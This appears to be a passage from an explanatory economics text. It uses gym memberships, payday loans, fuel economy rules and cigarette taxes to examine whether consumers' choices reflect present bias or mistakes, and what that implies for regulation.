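If Vera is naive, she pays the 75-dollar monthly fee because she expects to go 12 times a month, at 6.25 dollars a visit, but she goes only six times, at 12.50 dollars a visit. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will go only six times but joins anyway, because she would never go if she had to pay at the door. Her six visits are worth 84 dollars to her after subtracting the effort, which is more than the fee. An economist who sees her paying 12.50 dollars a visit cannot tell whether she has made a mistake or is sensibly paying to commit herself. If the fee were 85 dollars, only the naive Vera would join, and she would lose a dollar a month.

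### Three health clubs in New England

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three health clubs between 1997 and 2001, using billing records and a card system that logged each visit. Two of the clubs sold a ten-visit pass for 100 dollars. Their monthly membership usually cost 70 to 85 dollars without an employer's subsidy and renewed until the member cancelled. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year unless the member signed up again.

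The main results concern 866 people who chose a monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months they paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. With ten-visit passes, 80 percent of them would have paid less for the same number of visits. Among those who joined early enough for the researchers to follow them for several years, the average member spent $1,423 and would have saved $614 of it with the passes.

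The researchers also surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. On average, those who used a health club expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while members of the New England clubs went 4.17 times a month. These were different people, so the comparison is rough. But New England attendance was low for almost every combination of age, sex and club, so the Californians are unlikely to have actually gone twice as often.

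Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract, which cost them 187 dollars in fees. For a fifth of them, the gap was at least four months. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after a year.

### Were the members committing themselves?

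A sophisticated member might pay extra per visit to make herself exercise, but this does not explain why she would take months to cancel. Suppose Vera has stopped going, her β is now 0.7, and cancelling takes effort equivalent to 15 dollars. Her membership costs 70 dollars a month, or about 2.33 a day. Cancelling today feels like losing 15 dollars, while cancelling tomorrow feels like losing 0.7 × (15 + 2.33) = 12.13, so she would rather do it tomorrow.

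If she is naive, she reasons the same way every day and never cancels. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will want to wait again tomorrow, so she compares cancelling now with a longer delay. Waiting three days feels like a cost of 0.7 × (15 + 7) = 15.40 dollars, more than the 15 dollars for cancelling today, so she delays two days at most.

DellaVigna and Malmendier used a more realistic model, in which the effort of cancelling varies from day to day and even naive members eventually cancel. Sophisticated members with low attendance took less than 15 days on average to cancel, even with a β as low as 0.5. Naive members with a β of 0.7 took more than 60 days, about as long as real members did.

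Other rational explanations also fit poorly. Buying a ten-visit pass required only a short form, so avoiding paperwork cannot justify losing hundreds of dollars. Forgetting might explain late cancellations but not why people overestimated their attendance, and someone who knew she was forgetful would avoid a contract that renewed automatically. Not knowing about the cheaper option may explain some members' choices, but not those of one health insurer's customers. The insurer told them they could either get a discount on membership or pay $6 a visit, and those who chose a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit.

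DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that members were probably overconfident about their future self-control or about how efficiently they would get things done, but they cannot tell which from their data. They also consider pressure from sales staff a plausible explanation for some of the results. The estimated saving of 614 dollars is right only if members would have gone just as often with a pass, which may not be true of people like Vera who are less likely to go when each visit costs money.

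An economist who saw only the contracts would have concluded that monthly members exercised at least twice a week, since otherwise a pass would have been cheaper. A government that subsidized memberships on that assumption would overestimate the health benefits. Letting contracts expire by default might help more, since annual members at these clubs paid no more on average than they would have with passes.

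### Payday borrowers in Indiana

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower must repay on her next payday. A typical lender charges 15 dollars for every 100 dollars borrowed for two weeks, equivalent to an annual percentage rate (APR) of 391 percent. In 2011 and 2012, borrowers followed more than 80 percent of these loans with another within 30 days. Critics see this as evidence that people fall into debt traps they did not expect.

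Allcott, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022) with 1,205 customers at 41 branches of a payday lender in Indiana. In early 2019, they asked borrowers how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked a state database of loans from all lenders. On average, the borrowers predicted a 70 percent chance. Among those randomly assigned no reward for avoiding loans, 74 percent borrowed again.

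The 103 experts the researchers surveyed had expected a far larger error. When told that about 70 percent of borrowers would take out another loan, they guessed that the average borrower would predict only a 40 percent chance of doing so.

Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average. They may have learned from their earlier loans, but people who found the loans disappointing may also have stopped borrowing and so dropped out of the experienced group.

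People can expect to take out a loan without wanting to. To find out whether borrowers wanted to change their behaviour, Allcott and colleagues offered a $100 reward for taking out no payday loans for eight weeks. Borrowers chose between this reward and various guaranteed sums, and a computer carried out some of their choices. The borrowers expected the reward to reduce their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent.

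Consider a borrower who is indifferent to risk and happy with her own future decisions. The first dollar of the reward is worth 30 cents to her, because she already has a 30 percent chance of earning it. The last is worth 50 cents, because by then the reward has raised that chance to 50 percent. The average is 40 cents, so the whole reward is worth

(1 − 0.70 + ½ × 0.20) × 100 = 40 dollars.

The borrowers valued it at 52 dollars on average, even though their other choices showed that they disliked risk, which should have made them value it at less than 40. They were apparently willing to pay for help borrowing less. The researchers used these answers to estimate an average β of 0.74 to 0.83 and an average β̃ of 0.76 to 0.87, which means that the average borrower was present-biased but knew it.

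These estimates assume that borrowers reported their expectations honestly. Borrowers expected the reward to reduce borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it did so by only about 4. Some may have forgotten about the reward. Borrowers who had learned to predict their usual behaviour were no better at predicting how they would respond to something new.

### Adding up the fees

A borrower can know that she will borrow again without knowing how much it will cost. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested this at 77 payday loan stores in 11 American states. Staff handed out cash in envelopes, some printed with extra information. One version showed that borrowing $300 for three months would cost $270 in fees, compared with $15 on a credit card. Another compared the payday loan's APR with the APRs of other loans, and a third showed how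 many times people typically renewed a loan before paying it off.

Over the next four months, borrowers who had seen the total fees were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in each pay period, a reduction of 11 percent. They borrowed 55 dollars less per pay period on average, compared with 38 dollars less for those who had seen the APR comparison and 28 dollars less for those who had seen the information about renewals. A planner for finding small savings in the household budget had no effect.

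These 1,441 customers had taken out an average of nine payday loans in the previous year. Yet in a later telephone survey of 185 of them, about 40 percent did not know what it cost to borrow 300 dollars for three months, and most of those who gave an answer quoted the fee for a single pay period. Bertrand and Morse could not track loans from other companies, but the effect was just as large where the lender had no competitors nearby. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that the experiment held lenders' behaviour constant, but lenders required to give a warning might change their prices or sales methods.

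### Why borrowers predicted better than gym members

People predict their use of a payday loan better than their use of a gym. A borrower who cannot repay must go back to the store and pay another fee, about 53 dollars on the average loan in the Indiana study. She may do this several times in a few months, which gives her many chances to notice a pattern. A gym member who stays at home sees only the usual monthly charge and can tell herself that next month will be different.

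The contracts also affect who remains a customer. At the New England clubs, the cost per visit for monthly members rose from $17.27 in the first six months to $22.56 in the next six. Annual members who rarely went tended to leave when their contracts expired, and those who stayed went more often than the original group had.

The difference in accuracy between gym members' and payday borrowers' predictions is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. Predicting whether one will borrow at least once in eight weeks is easier than predicting how many times one will visit a gym, especially when most people do borrow. The payday study also compared predictions with what the same group of people did, while the gym forecasts came from a separate survey. And inexperienced borrowers did make substantial errors.

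A high price and a bad reputation are poor evidence that customers misunderstand a product. To justify banning payday loans as protection against mistakes, a government would have to show that the mistakes cost borrowers more than the loans are worth to them.

### Bans, loan limits and breaks between loans

In a 2020 version of their paper, Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate policies. They judged borrowers' welfare by the preferences people have before they are tempted to borrow. The table shows the benefit of payday lending to borrowers with the estimated biases, as a percentage of what people without present bias would gain under a typical 500-dollar loan limit. The two columns differ in how quickly the value of borrowing an extra dollar is assumed to fall as the loan gets larger.

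| Policy | Value falls quickly | Value falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| $500 loan limit | 95.9% | 88.8% |
| $400 loan limit | 88.7% | 80.4% |
| $500 limit, and repayment by the third payday | 97.4% | 92.8% |
| Ban that pushes borrowers to loans with a 25% fee | 90.3% | 74.6% |
| Ban on all such borrowing | 0% | 0% |

A ban or a tighter loan limit takes away loans that people value, while a limit on repeat borrowing makes them repay sooner, as they had wanted to. But when the researchers assumed that borrowers' ability to repay varied much more from payday to payday, even the limit on repeat borrowing did harm, because it forced some people to repay at a bad time.

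Borrowers seem to recognize this risk. In the survey, 90 percent wanted at least some extra motivation to avoid payday loans, but only 28 percent thought that a law against borrowing on more than three paydays in a row would be good for them.

In the simulations, borrowers gained from access to the loans even when their biases were as large as the experts had guessed. The case against a ban therefore depends less on borrowers' accurate predictions than one might expect. It depends heavily on how much people need the money, which the researchers inferred partly from the size of the loans they chose. If someone needs a loan only because she failed to save for a predictable bill, this method may overstate how much she benefits from being able to borrow. However, the researchers found no sign that households in states with bans kept more money in reserve.

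### Interest caps and current rules

States usually ban payday loans by capping the interest rate. At 36 percent a year, a lender can charge only about $1.38 on a two-week loan of $100, which is too little to cover the costs of making such a small loan and the risk of default. In 2019, eighteen states effectively banned payday lending.

Studies of how these laws affect borrowers have produced mixed results. Jonathan Zinman reported in 2010 that after Oregon introduced a cap, many former payday borrowers turned to overdrafts or paid their bills late. But Brian Melzer found in 2011 that access to payday loans made it harder for households to pay their mortgage, rent and utility bills. These findings are hard to combine into a single measure of welfare. They are also hard to apply to a limit on repeat borrowing, which changes the loans without abolishing them.

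Federal regulation of payday loans has weakened. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required many lenders to check whether customers could afford to repay, and imposed a 30-day break after three consecutive loans. The bureau withdrew those requirements in 2020 but kept restrictions on how lenders collect payments. According to CU Times' *CFPB Pulls Back on Payday Loan Rule Enforcement* (2025), these stop lenders from trying again after two failed attempts to withdraw money from a borrower's account. They were due to take effect on March 30, 2025, but two days earlier the bureau announced that it would not prioritize enforcing them. The National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the bureau confirmed plans to reconsider what remained of the rule.

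Many states have their own limits on repeat borrowing, but most have little effect. Indiana, for example, requires a seven-day break after five consecutive loans from the same lender. Because this is shorter than a pay cycle, customers can usually borrow again before they run out of money.

Lenders can also get around interest caps. Oregon caps interest at 36 percent, but The Corvallis Advocate's *Lawsuit Could Undo Oregon's Ban on High Interest Predatory Loans* (2026) reports that lenders have made more than 31,000 loans above the cap since 2020, worth at least 61 million dollars, with some out-of-state lenders relying on a federal banking law. These loans average about 2,000 dollars, far more than a typical payday loan. Oregon passed a law applying its cap to these out-of-state lenders for loans of up to 50,000 dollars. PYMNTS's *Trade Groups Sue Oregon Over Law That Could Reshape Interstate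 Lending* (2026) reports that three industry groups challenged the law in court. Megaw's *Judge Lets Oregon Keep Enforcing Its 36% Loan Interest Cap* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, a federal judge largely refused to block it.

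## Car buyers and the cost of fuel

A car buyer also has to predict how far she will drive, because the car's running cost depends on it. Suppose Elena drives 15,000 miles a year and gasoline costs 3.50 dollars a gallon. She is choosing between two cars that are identical except that one travels 25 miles on a gallon (25 mpg) and the other travels 30. The first uses 600 gallons a year and the second 500, so the second saves her 350 dollars a year. Over 14 years, those savings are worth about 3,950 dollars today at a discount rate of 3 percent, which treats 103 dollars next year as equal to 100 dollars now.

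If the 30-mpg car costs 2,000 dollars more, Elena would gain about 1,950 dollars by buying it. But if she counts only the first two and a half years of fuel savings, she expects to save 875 dollars, which is less than the extra price, so she buys the other car.

Engineers often calculate that a more efficient car or appliance would pay for itself, yet people do not buy it. Economists call this the energy efficiency gap, and they disagree about what causes it and whether it exists. If people like Elena are making a mistake, rules that require more efficient cars can save them money as well as reduce pollution. But the same rules may make her worse off if the efficient car has a drawback that the engineers left out, such as slower acceleration.

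### Inferring the value of fuel economy from car prices

Efficient cars tend to be smaller and less powerful, so comparing their prices with those of inefficient cars does not show how much buyers value fuel savings alone. Many studies therefore follow the prices of the same models as the price of gasoline changes. If gasoline goes up by 1 dollar a gallon, the 25-mpg car costs Elena an extra 100 dollars a year compared with the 30-mpg one, or about 1,130 dollars over 14 years. The cars themselves have not changed, so if the difference between their prices grows by 1,130 dollars, buyers are counting all of the extra fuel cost. If it grows by 565 dollars, they are counting half.

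Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, used this method on sales of new and used cars. They calculated the discount rates that would explain buyers' behaviour and found a range similar to the interest rates people pay on car loans. They saw little evidence that buyers were short-sighted.

In 2014, Hunt Allcott and Nathan Wozny found that used car buyers counted 76 percent of future fuel costs if they took their forecasts from the oil futures market, but only 55 percent if they expected the current gasoline price to last. In 2016, James Sallee, Sarah West and Wei Fan found that used car buyers counted fuel costs in full.

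Two other studies did not rely on gasoline prices. Benjamin Leard, Joshua Linn and Yichen Christy Zhou examined how car sales and prices changed as manufacturers adopted new engine technology. Kenneth Gillingham, Sébastien Houde and Arthur van Benthem studied Hyundai and Kia models whose official fuel economy ratings the manufacturers had to correct. If a correction added 600 dollars to a car's expected lifetime fuel costs, the car's price fell by only about 100 to 230 dollars.

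The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compares these results in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The figures in the table use discount rates between 1.3 and 7 percent.

| Study | Cars | What changed | Share of future fuel costs that buyers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busse and colleagues | New and used, 1999–2008 | Gasoline prices | 62–100% |
| Allcott and Wozny | Used, 1999–2008 | Gasoline prices | 55% or 76% |
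| Sallee, West and Fan | Used, 1999–2008 | Gasoline prices | 101% |
| Leard, Linn and Zhou | New, 2009–2014 | Engine technology | 54% |
| Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem | New, 2011–2014 | Official ratings | 16–39% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of discount rate. Suppose Elena would pay up to 2,320 dollars extra for the 30-mpg car. That is 59 percent of the present value of the fuel savings at a discount rate of 3 percent, 76 percent at 7 percent, and all of it at 12 percent. If she has to borrow at 12 percent to buy the car, she is not making a mistake. The results also depend on researchers' assumptions about how far people drive and how long cars last.

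Buyers may also pay more attention to gasoline prices, which they see every time they fill up, than to a corrected rating, which they can easily miss. This would help explain the low figure in the Hyundai and Kia study. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Leard, Linn and Katalin Springel also used gasoline prices, for new cars sold between 2010 and 2018, and found that buyers counted only 22 percent of fuel costs. They found that low-income households undervalued fuel costs more than others did. Even professionals may undervalue fuel costs somewhat, since Sallee and his co-authors estimated that fleet operators and manufacturers trading in bulk counted 70 to 86 percent of them.

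The average buyer probably considers fuel costs, but these studies' estimates differ too much to show how heavily. To judge whether standards help buyers, a government also needs to know why some people undervalue fuel economy.

### Telling people what energy will cost

One possible reason is that people misunderstand fuel economy. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed in 2008 that miles per gallon is a misleading measure. Over 15,000 miles, replacing a 15-mpg car with a 20-mpg one saves 250 gallons, while replacing a 40-mpg car with a 50-mpg one saves only 75, although the second improvement sounds twice as large.

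If ignorance or inattention were the main problem, accurate information should lead people to choose more efficient cars. Allcott and Christopher Knittel tested this in two experiments, published in 2019, that gave new-car shoppers information about fuel costs at dealerships and online. The information had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. New cars in the United States already carry a fuel economy label, so the shoppers may have had little left to learn.

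Allcott and Knittel concluded that anyone who defends stricter standards as a way to save buyers money must point to another kind of mistake. Without one, the large savings in official forecasts may not exist. One possible mistake is present bias, since buyers pay the higher price of an efficient car now and save on fuel later.

Information about running costs did affect choices in a light bulb experiment that Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky published in 2015. A 14-watt compact fluorescent bulb gives about as much light as a 60-watt incandescent one. Over 8,000 hours of use, it saves 368 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about $37 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Participants chose online between the two types at a range of prices, and some then learned how much each would cost to run before choosing again. Those who received this information became willing to pay more for the fluorescent bulbs,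 but some still preferred incandescent ones. In a second experiment, at a home improvement store, similar information did not clearly increase sales of efficient bulbs.

Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that a moderate subsidy for efficient bulbs could make people better off, but that ignorance and inattention alone did not justify banning incandescent ones. Suppose shoppers overlook 3 dollars of the savings from an efficient bulb. A 3-dollar subsidy corrects the error and, unlike a ban, still lets someone buy an incandescent bulb if she would gladly pay 10 dollars extra for its light.

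### Slower cars and other hidden drawbacks

Unlike Elena's two cars, real cars rarely differ only in fuel economy. Manufacturers can use the same improvement in engine technology to save fuel or to make a car faster, and they tend to choose speed when fuel economy standards do not change.

Suppose a better engine could either save Elena 1,000 dollars in fuel or give her acceleration that she values at 1,500 dollars. She is right to choose the faster car, even though that choice looks wasteful to an engineer who calculates only fuel costs. She will make the same purchase if she values the acceleration at 700 dollars but counts only 540 dollars of the fuel savings, and in that case she loses 300 dollars.

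Leard, Linn and Zhou found that buyers would pay about three times as much for better performance as for a comparable improvement in fuel economy. They calculated that making cars 1 percent more efficient at the expense of performance would leave buyers slightly worse off, even though they undervalue fuel savings. Leard, Linn and Springel, by contrast, estimated that the standards in force between 2012 and 2022 made buyers better off, because buyers neglected so much of the cost of fuel that the savings outweighed both higher prices and lost horsepower. In more recent unpublished work, Asa Watten and Soren Anderson find that the trade-off between fuel economy and performance may have become smaller.

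Hidden drawbacks can therefore explain part of the energy efficiency gap, but they are a poor explanation for the Hyundai and Kia results. Those cars had the same engines and acceleration before and after the manufacturers corrected the ratings. If buyers had counted fuel costs in full, prices should have fallen by the full extra fuel cost.

### Two ways to count the same fuel

In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its "endangerment finding", the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency's analysis of the repeal shows how much can depend on whether a government treats consumers' choices as mistakes.

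To predict what people will buy, the EPA assumes that car buyers consider only the first 2.5 years of fuel savings. Manufacturers had consistently told the agency that buyers would pay for about two or three years' worth, and surveys found similar results. The agency had made the same assumption in 2024, under President Biden, when it introduced stricter standards. But when it calculated whether those standards were worthwhile, it counted fuel savings over the vehicles' whole lives. It reasoned that people would benefit from the later savings even if they had ignored them when they bought the car.

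The 2026 analysis calculates the result both ways, for two forecasts of fuel prices. The table shows the net benefit of repeal from 2027 to 2055, in billions of 2024 dollars. A negative number means repeal does more harm than good.

| Scenario | Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | Net benefit at a 3% discount rate | Net benefit at a 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Standard forecast | All | −180 | 89 |
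| A2 | Low oil price | All | 250 | 320 |
| A3 | Standard forecast | First 2.5 years | 790 | 600 |
| A4 | Low oil price | First 2.5 years | 920 | 680 |

Scenarios A1 and A3 contain the same vehicles, burning the same amount of fuel. At a discount rate of 3 percent, counting fuel costs over a shorter period leaves out most of them and turns a loss of 180 billion dollars from repeal into a gain of 790 billion. The other comparisons do not change from a loss to a gain, but the shorter period still adds at least 360 billion dollars to the benefits of repeal.

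The EPA justifies the shorter period by arguing that buyers may have good reasons for ignoring the later savings. Efficient vehicles may have drawbacks that its model leaves out, and these could cancel out those savings. The agency accepts that inattention and omitted drawbacks are probably both present. It therefore treats its two estimates as limits, with the first likely to overstate the cost of repeal and the second likely to understate it.

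Presenting a range is reasonable when the evidence is so mixed, but the second method assumes hidden drawbacks without measuring them. In Elena's case, it would count 875 dollars of fuel savings and assume that the other 3,075 dollars exactly equal the value of whatever she gives up. The 2.5-year figure began as a prediction of what people buy, and even an accurate prediction would not justify using the figure to measure what is good for them.

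The evidence for the prediction does not support that use either. The EPA notes that 2.5 years is close to the figure from the Hyundai and Kia study, where buyers behaved as if they counted a little less than three years of fuel costs. But the cars in that study had not changed, so hidden drawbacks cannot explain how those buyers behaved.

The EPA also treats heavy trucks inconsistently. It assumes that trucking companies will adopt technology that takes up to ten years to pay for itself, because fuel is a large expense and they have to compete. Yet for trucks, too, scenarios A3 and A4 count only the first 2.5 years of fuel costs. The agency acknowledges that counting more years would increase the fuel cost of repeal for trucks.

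Some commentators asked the EPA to assume that car buyers consider more years of fuel savings, since the preferred estimate of Leard, Linn and Zhou implies about seven. The agency replied that no single study deserved priority. It also pointed out that if buyers considered more years, manufacturers would make more efficient cars even without standards, so repeal would probably have smaller costs and benefits.

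### Estimating the drawbacks directly

Resources for the Future (2026), a Washington research institute, tried to estimate the hidden drawbacks instead of assuming them. Its model includes how households choose between vehicles, how long they keep them, and how manufacturers set prices. It covers cars and light trucks from 2026 to 2050 and uses a 3 percent discount rate.

Resources for the Future calculates that the EPA's method implies the standards would have cost consumers $665 billion by making them buy vehicles they did not want. Using its own model, the institute estimates that cost at $114 billion. The $551 billion difference comes entirely from different interpretations of consumers' choices.

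| Effect of repealing the standards for cars and light trucks | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Benefit to consumers before counting fuel, mainly from lower prices | 717 |
| Consumers' extra fuel costs | −887 |
| Extra profits for manufacturers | 864 |
| Damage from greenhouse gases | −1,400 |
| Total | −710 |

Consumers lose $170 billion in this estimate, while manufacturers gain much more. The EPA had assumed that manufacturers pass on all the costs of meeting the standards to buyers. Resources for the Future predicts that manufacturers would have absorbed many of these costs, so repeal would lower the average price of a gasoline vehicle in 2032 by $1,808, less than the EPA's estimate of $2,400.

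Consumers and manufacturers together gain 694 billion dollars from repeal in these figures. Repeal causes an overall loss only if one counts the damage from greenhouse gases, and the agency left that damage out of its totals. The case for the standards in this analysis therefore rests mainly on an externality and less on consumers' mistakes.

The estimate of 114 billion dollars is also uncertain. Economists who build such models have to infer what people want from what they buy, which is difficult if some purchases are mistakes. The Resources for the Future model assumes that manufacturers will not reduce fuel economy below its 2025 level after repeal, which the institute says may understate the harm.

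### The case against fuel economy standards

Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi made an influential case against such rules in a 2013 article about American standards for cars, light bulbs and household appliances. They found that the standards had a negligible effect on greenhouse gases, and that most of the benefits in official estimates were savings for buyers. Regulators could count these savings as benefits only by assuming that consumers were irrational.

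The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American fuel economy standards, took this argument further when it proposed weakening them in December 2025. Citing Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference, NHTSA's *PRIA Appendix 2* (2025) assumes that the freedom to buy a less efficient car cannot make people worse off. If a rule raises the price of such a car enough that Elena buys a more efficient one instead, the analysis counts the change as a loss to her, however much fuel she saves.

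To measure that loss, the analysis uses the price of compliance credits. A manufacturer that missed the standard could buy credits from one that had exceeded it. If customers were happy to switch to efficient cars, manufacturers could meet a stricter standard easily and credits would stay cheap. Instead, credit prices rose markedly as the standards became stricter. NHTSA uses the formula

cost per vehicle = k₀(MPG − MPG₀)² / 2σ₀,

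where MPG₀ is the average fuel economy without any standard and σ₀ measures how readily buyers switch between efficient and inefficient vehicles. The number k₀ is a constant. As in the earlier example of a mistaken valuation, the cost grows with the square of the distance from the best quantity, but here the best quantity is whatever buyers would choose for themselves.

For the 2031 model year, NHTSA compared an average of 48.8 mpg under the existing standards with 41.3 mpg under the proposed ones, a difference of 7.5 mpg. Each extra mile per gallon in this range cost an average of 220 dollars, so the proposal would save buyers about 1,650 dollars per vehicle.

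Credit prices are useful evidence of how hard it is to sell efficient cars, but not of why it is hard. Suppose the 30-mpg car costs 2,000 dollars more to make and Elena will pay only 875 dollars extra for it. The manufacturer has to give up 1,125 dollars to sell it to her, so it will pay up to that much for a credit instead. The credit is worth the same whether Elena dislikes something about the car or has ignored most of the fuel savings. But making her pay the full 2,000 dollars would leave her 1,125 dollars worse off if she dislikes something about the car, and 1,950 dollars better off if she has ignored the savings.

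A stronger argument against standards does not require buyers to be rational. People drive very different distances, but standards change the cars available to all of them. Someone who drives 5,000 miles a year would save only about 1,320 dollars over 14 years with the 30-mpg car, so paying an extra 2,000 dollars for it would be a mistake. NHTSA adds that standards apply to a car's laboratory rating, not to the fuel it burns, so a car that is driven every day counts the same as one that is never driven.

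A gasoline tax avoids this problem because people who drive more pay more. The Cato Institute's *Are Home Buyers Myopic?* describes research that found car buyers to be relatively attentive to fuel costs, which would make a gasoline tax a better way to reduce pollution than fuel economy standards. But if many buyers neglect fuel costs, they will also neglect part of the tax when they choose a car, and standards could then help alongside the tax.

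### The 2026 fuel economy rule

The proposal is now a final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which the head of NHTSA signed on September 25, 2026, and the government released three days later. The agency expects vehicles to average about 34.9 mpg in the 2031 model year under the new standards, compared with 50.4 mpg under the Biden administration's rules. The rule will mainly affect vehicles from the 2028 model year on, because manufacturers have already built most of the earlier ones, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026).

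The Department of Transportation promoted the rule as a way to cut the average cost of a new vehicle by about 1,300 dollars. But Muller (2026), in *Cheaper cars, costlier commutes*, reports that the department itself predicts more than 1,600 dollars in extra fuel costs over the vehicle's life, in present value. By those figures, the average buyer loses at least 300 dollars, unless the less efficient vehicle has other features worth more than that to her. The war with Iran has also raised gasoline prices, which would increase the loss if they stay high.

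St. John (2026) reports in *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* that on October 2, 2026, five organizations asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. A victory for them may have less effect than the difference between 34.9 and 50.4 mpg suggests, because Congress reduced the fines for missing fuel economy standards to zero in July 2025. Unless Congress restores the fines, manufacturers could ignore stricter standards without penalty.

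## Taxes on cigarettes and sugary drinks

The case for fuel economy standards depended heavily on greenhouse gases, which harm other people. Smoking mostly harms the smoker, so the right cigarette tax depends mainly on whether smokers take that harm into account when they choose to smoke.

### A theory of rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational. In their model, an addict has stable preferences and plans ahead. His past smoking is represented by a stock that grows with every cigarette and fades over time. A larger stock makes him less satisfied with any given amount of smoking but makes him want the next cigarette more. He understands both effects, so he considers the "full price" of a cigarette, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm to his future.

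Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs Paul 8 dollars, gives him pleasure worth 12 dollars, and causes later harm that he counts as a 6-dollar loss. It also strengthens his habit, so a pack next month will give him 3 dollars' more pleasure. If he expects to smoke next month, today's pack is worth a net 12 + 3 − 8 − 6 = 1 dollar to him, and he buys it. Now the government announces a tax that will make him quit next month. He can no longer count the extra 3 dollars, so today's pack is worth a net −2 dollars and he stops at once.

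An addict who ignored the future would keep smoking as before until the price rose. Becker and Murphy therefore treat a response to expected price rises as a major way to distinguish addicts who consider the future from those who don't. They also cite an estimate that smoking per person had fallen by 34 percent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers, which suggests that many smokers cared about future harm.

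Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because of a divorce, a lost job or some other unhappy event, and would be even unhappier without the drug. Their definition of rationality is also broad enough to include someone who gives the future very little weight.

If Paul is rational in this sense, a tax cannot make him better off by getting him to smoke less, because he would already smoke less if that were better for him. The only remaining reason to tax cigarettes is the harm smoking does to others, such as second-hand smoke and medical bills that other people pay.

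### Adding present bias

In early tests of the theory, economists checked whether people smoked less in the year before a price rise. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, doubted that smokers could foresee a price rise a year ahead, because American states had enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes that far in advance. They looked instead at the weeks or months between when a state enacted a tax and when it took effect.

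Cigarette sales rose between the announcement of a tax increase and its start, because people stocked up. After California announced in November 1988 that its tax would go from 10 to 35 cents in January, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. To measure smoking rather than purchases, Gruber and Kőszegi used birth records, which note how much each mother smokes and cover about 4 million births a year. These women smoked less after a state announced a tax increase but before it took effect. This is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead, though new mothers are not typical smokers.

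People who look ahead may still fail to carry out their plans. Gruber and Kőszegi kept Becker and Murphy's model of addiction but gave the smoker present bias, the extra weight on immediate costs and benefits that leads gym members to skip planned visits. Like Becker and Murphy's smoker, this one cuts down when he expects a price rise, because smoking less now will make it easier to quit later. The two models' predictions were too similar to tell apart with the data.

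Other evidence favours present bias. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. Some bet with friends that they would stop, and participants in one study tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A rational smoker has no reason to punish himself this way. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent of them had quit by then. A defender of rational addiction could say that people try to quit to find out how hard it is. However, the average smoker tried every eight and a half months, and a rational smoker would need fewer attempts to learn this.

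Present bias greatly increases the best tax because the harm is so large. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, and Gruber and Kőszegi valued each lost year at 99,110 dollars, which comes to 30.45 dollars a pack. They assumed a β of 0.9 over a month, so a smoker ignores a tenth of the future harm, or about 3 dollars a pack. The best tax is somewhat lower than that for a sophisticated smoker, who already smokes less today to restrain his future self. Their estimates ranged from 33 cents to 2.89 dollars a pack, depending on how quickly the effects of past smoking fade. They ruled out the lowest estimate because it implies that smokers adjust to new prices more slowly than they actually do, and concluded that the tax should be at least a dollar higher than harm to others alone would justify. American cigarette taxes then averaged 65 cents a pack.

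This calculation is based on smokers' long-run preferences and leaves out illness before death. The best tax would be even higher for naive smokers.

### Are smokers happier when taxes rise?

Since both models can explain the same purchases, some economists have asked smokers how they feel. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used surveys from the United States and Canada. They used characteristics such as age, education and income to predict how likely each person was to smoke, then compared likely smokers with other people in the same state or province. Comparing actual smokers before and after a tax rise would have been misleading, because the tax changes who smokes.

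People who were likely to smoke were less often unhappy when cigarette taxes were higher. In the United States, each extra cent of tax reduced their chance of being unhappy by 0.156 percentage points. By that estimate, a 50-cent tax would reduce their unhappiness as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top, an effect that seems too large to be true.

Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, found the opposite in surveys of 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions. A 50 percent price rise lowered likely smokers' life satisfaction by 0.09 points on a four-point scale. The result held when they copied details of the earlier method, and they suggest that the American result may reflect smoking bans and other policies rather than taxes. *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?* also reports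 preliminary American results in which smokers who faced higher taxes were less satisfied.

These surveys give little support to the claim that taxes make smokers feel better. They do not show that taxes harm smokers either, because smokers bear the cost immediately but get much of the health benefit years later. A naive smoker would also resent the tax, since he thinks he can quit without it.

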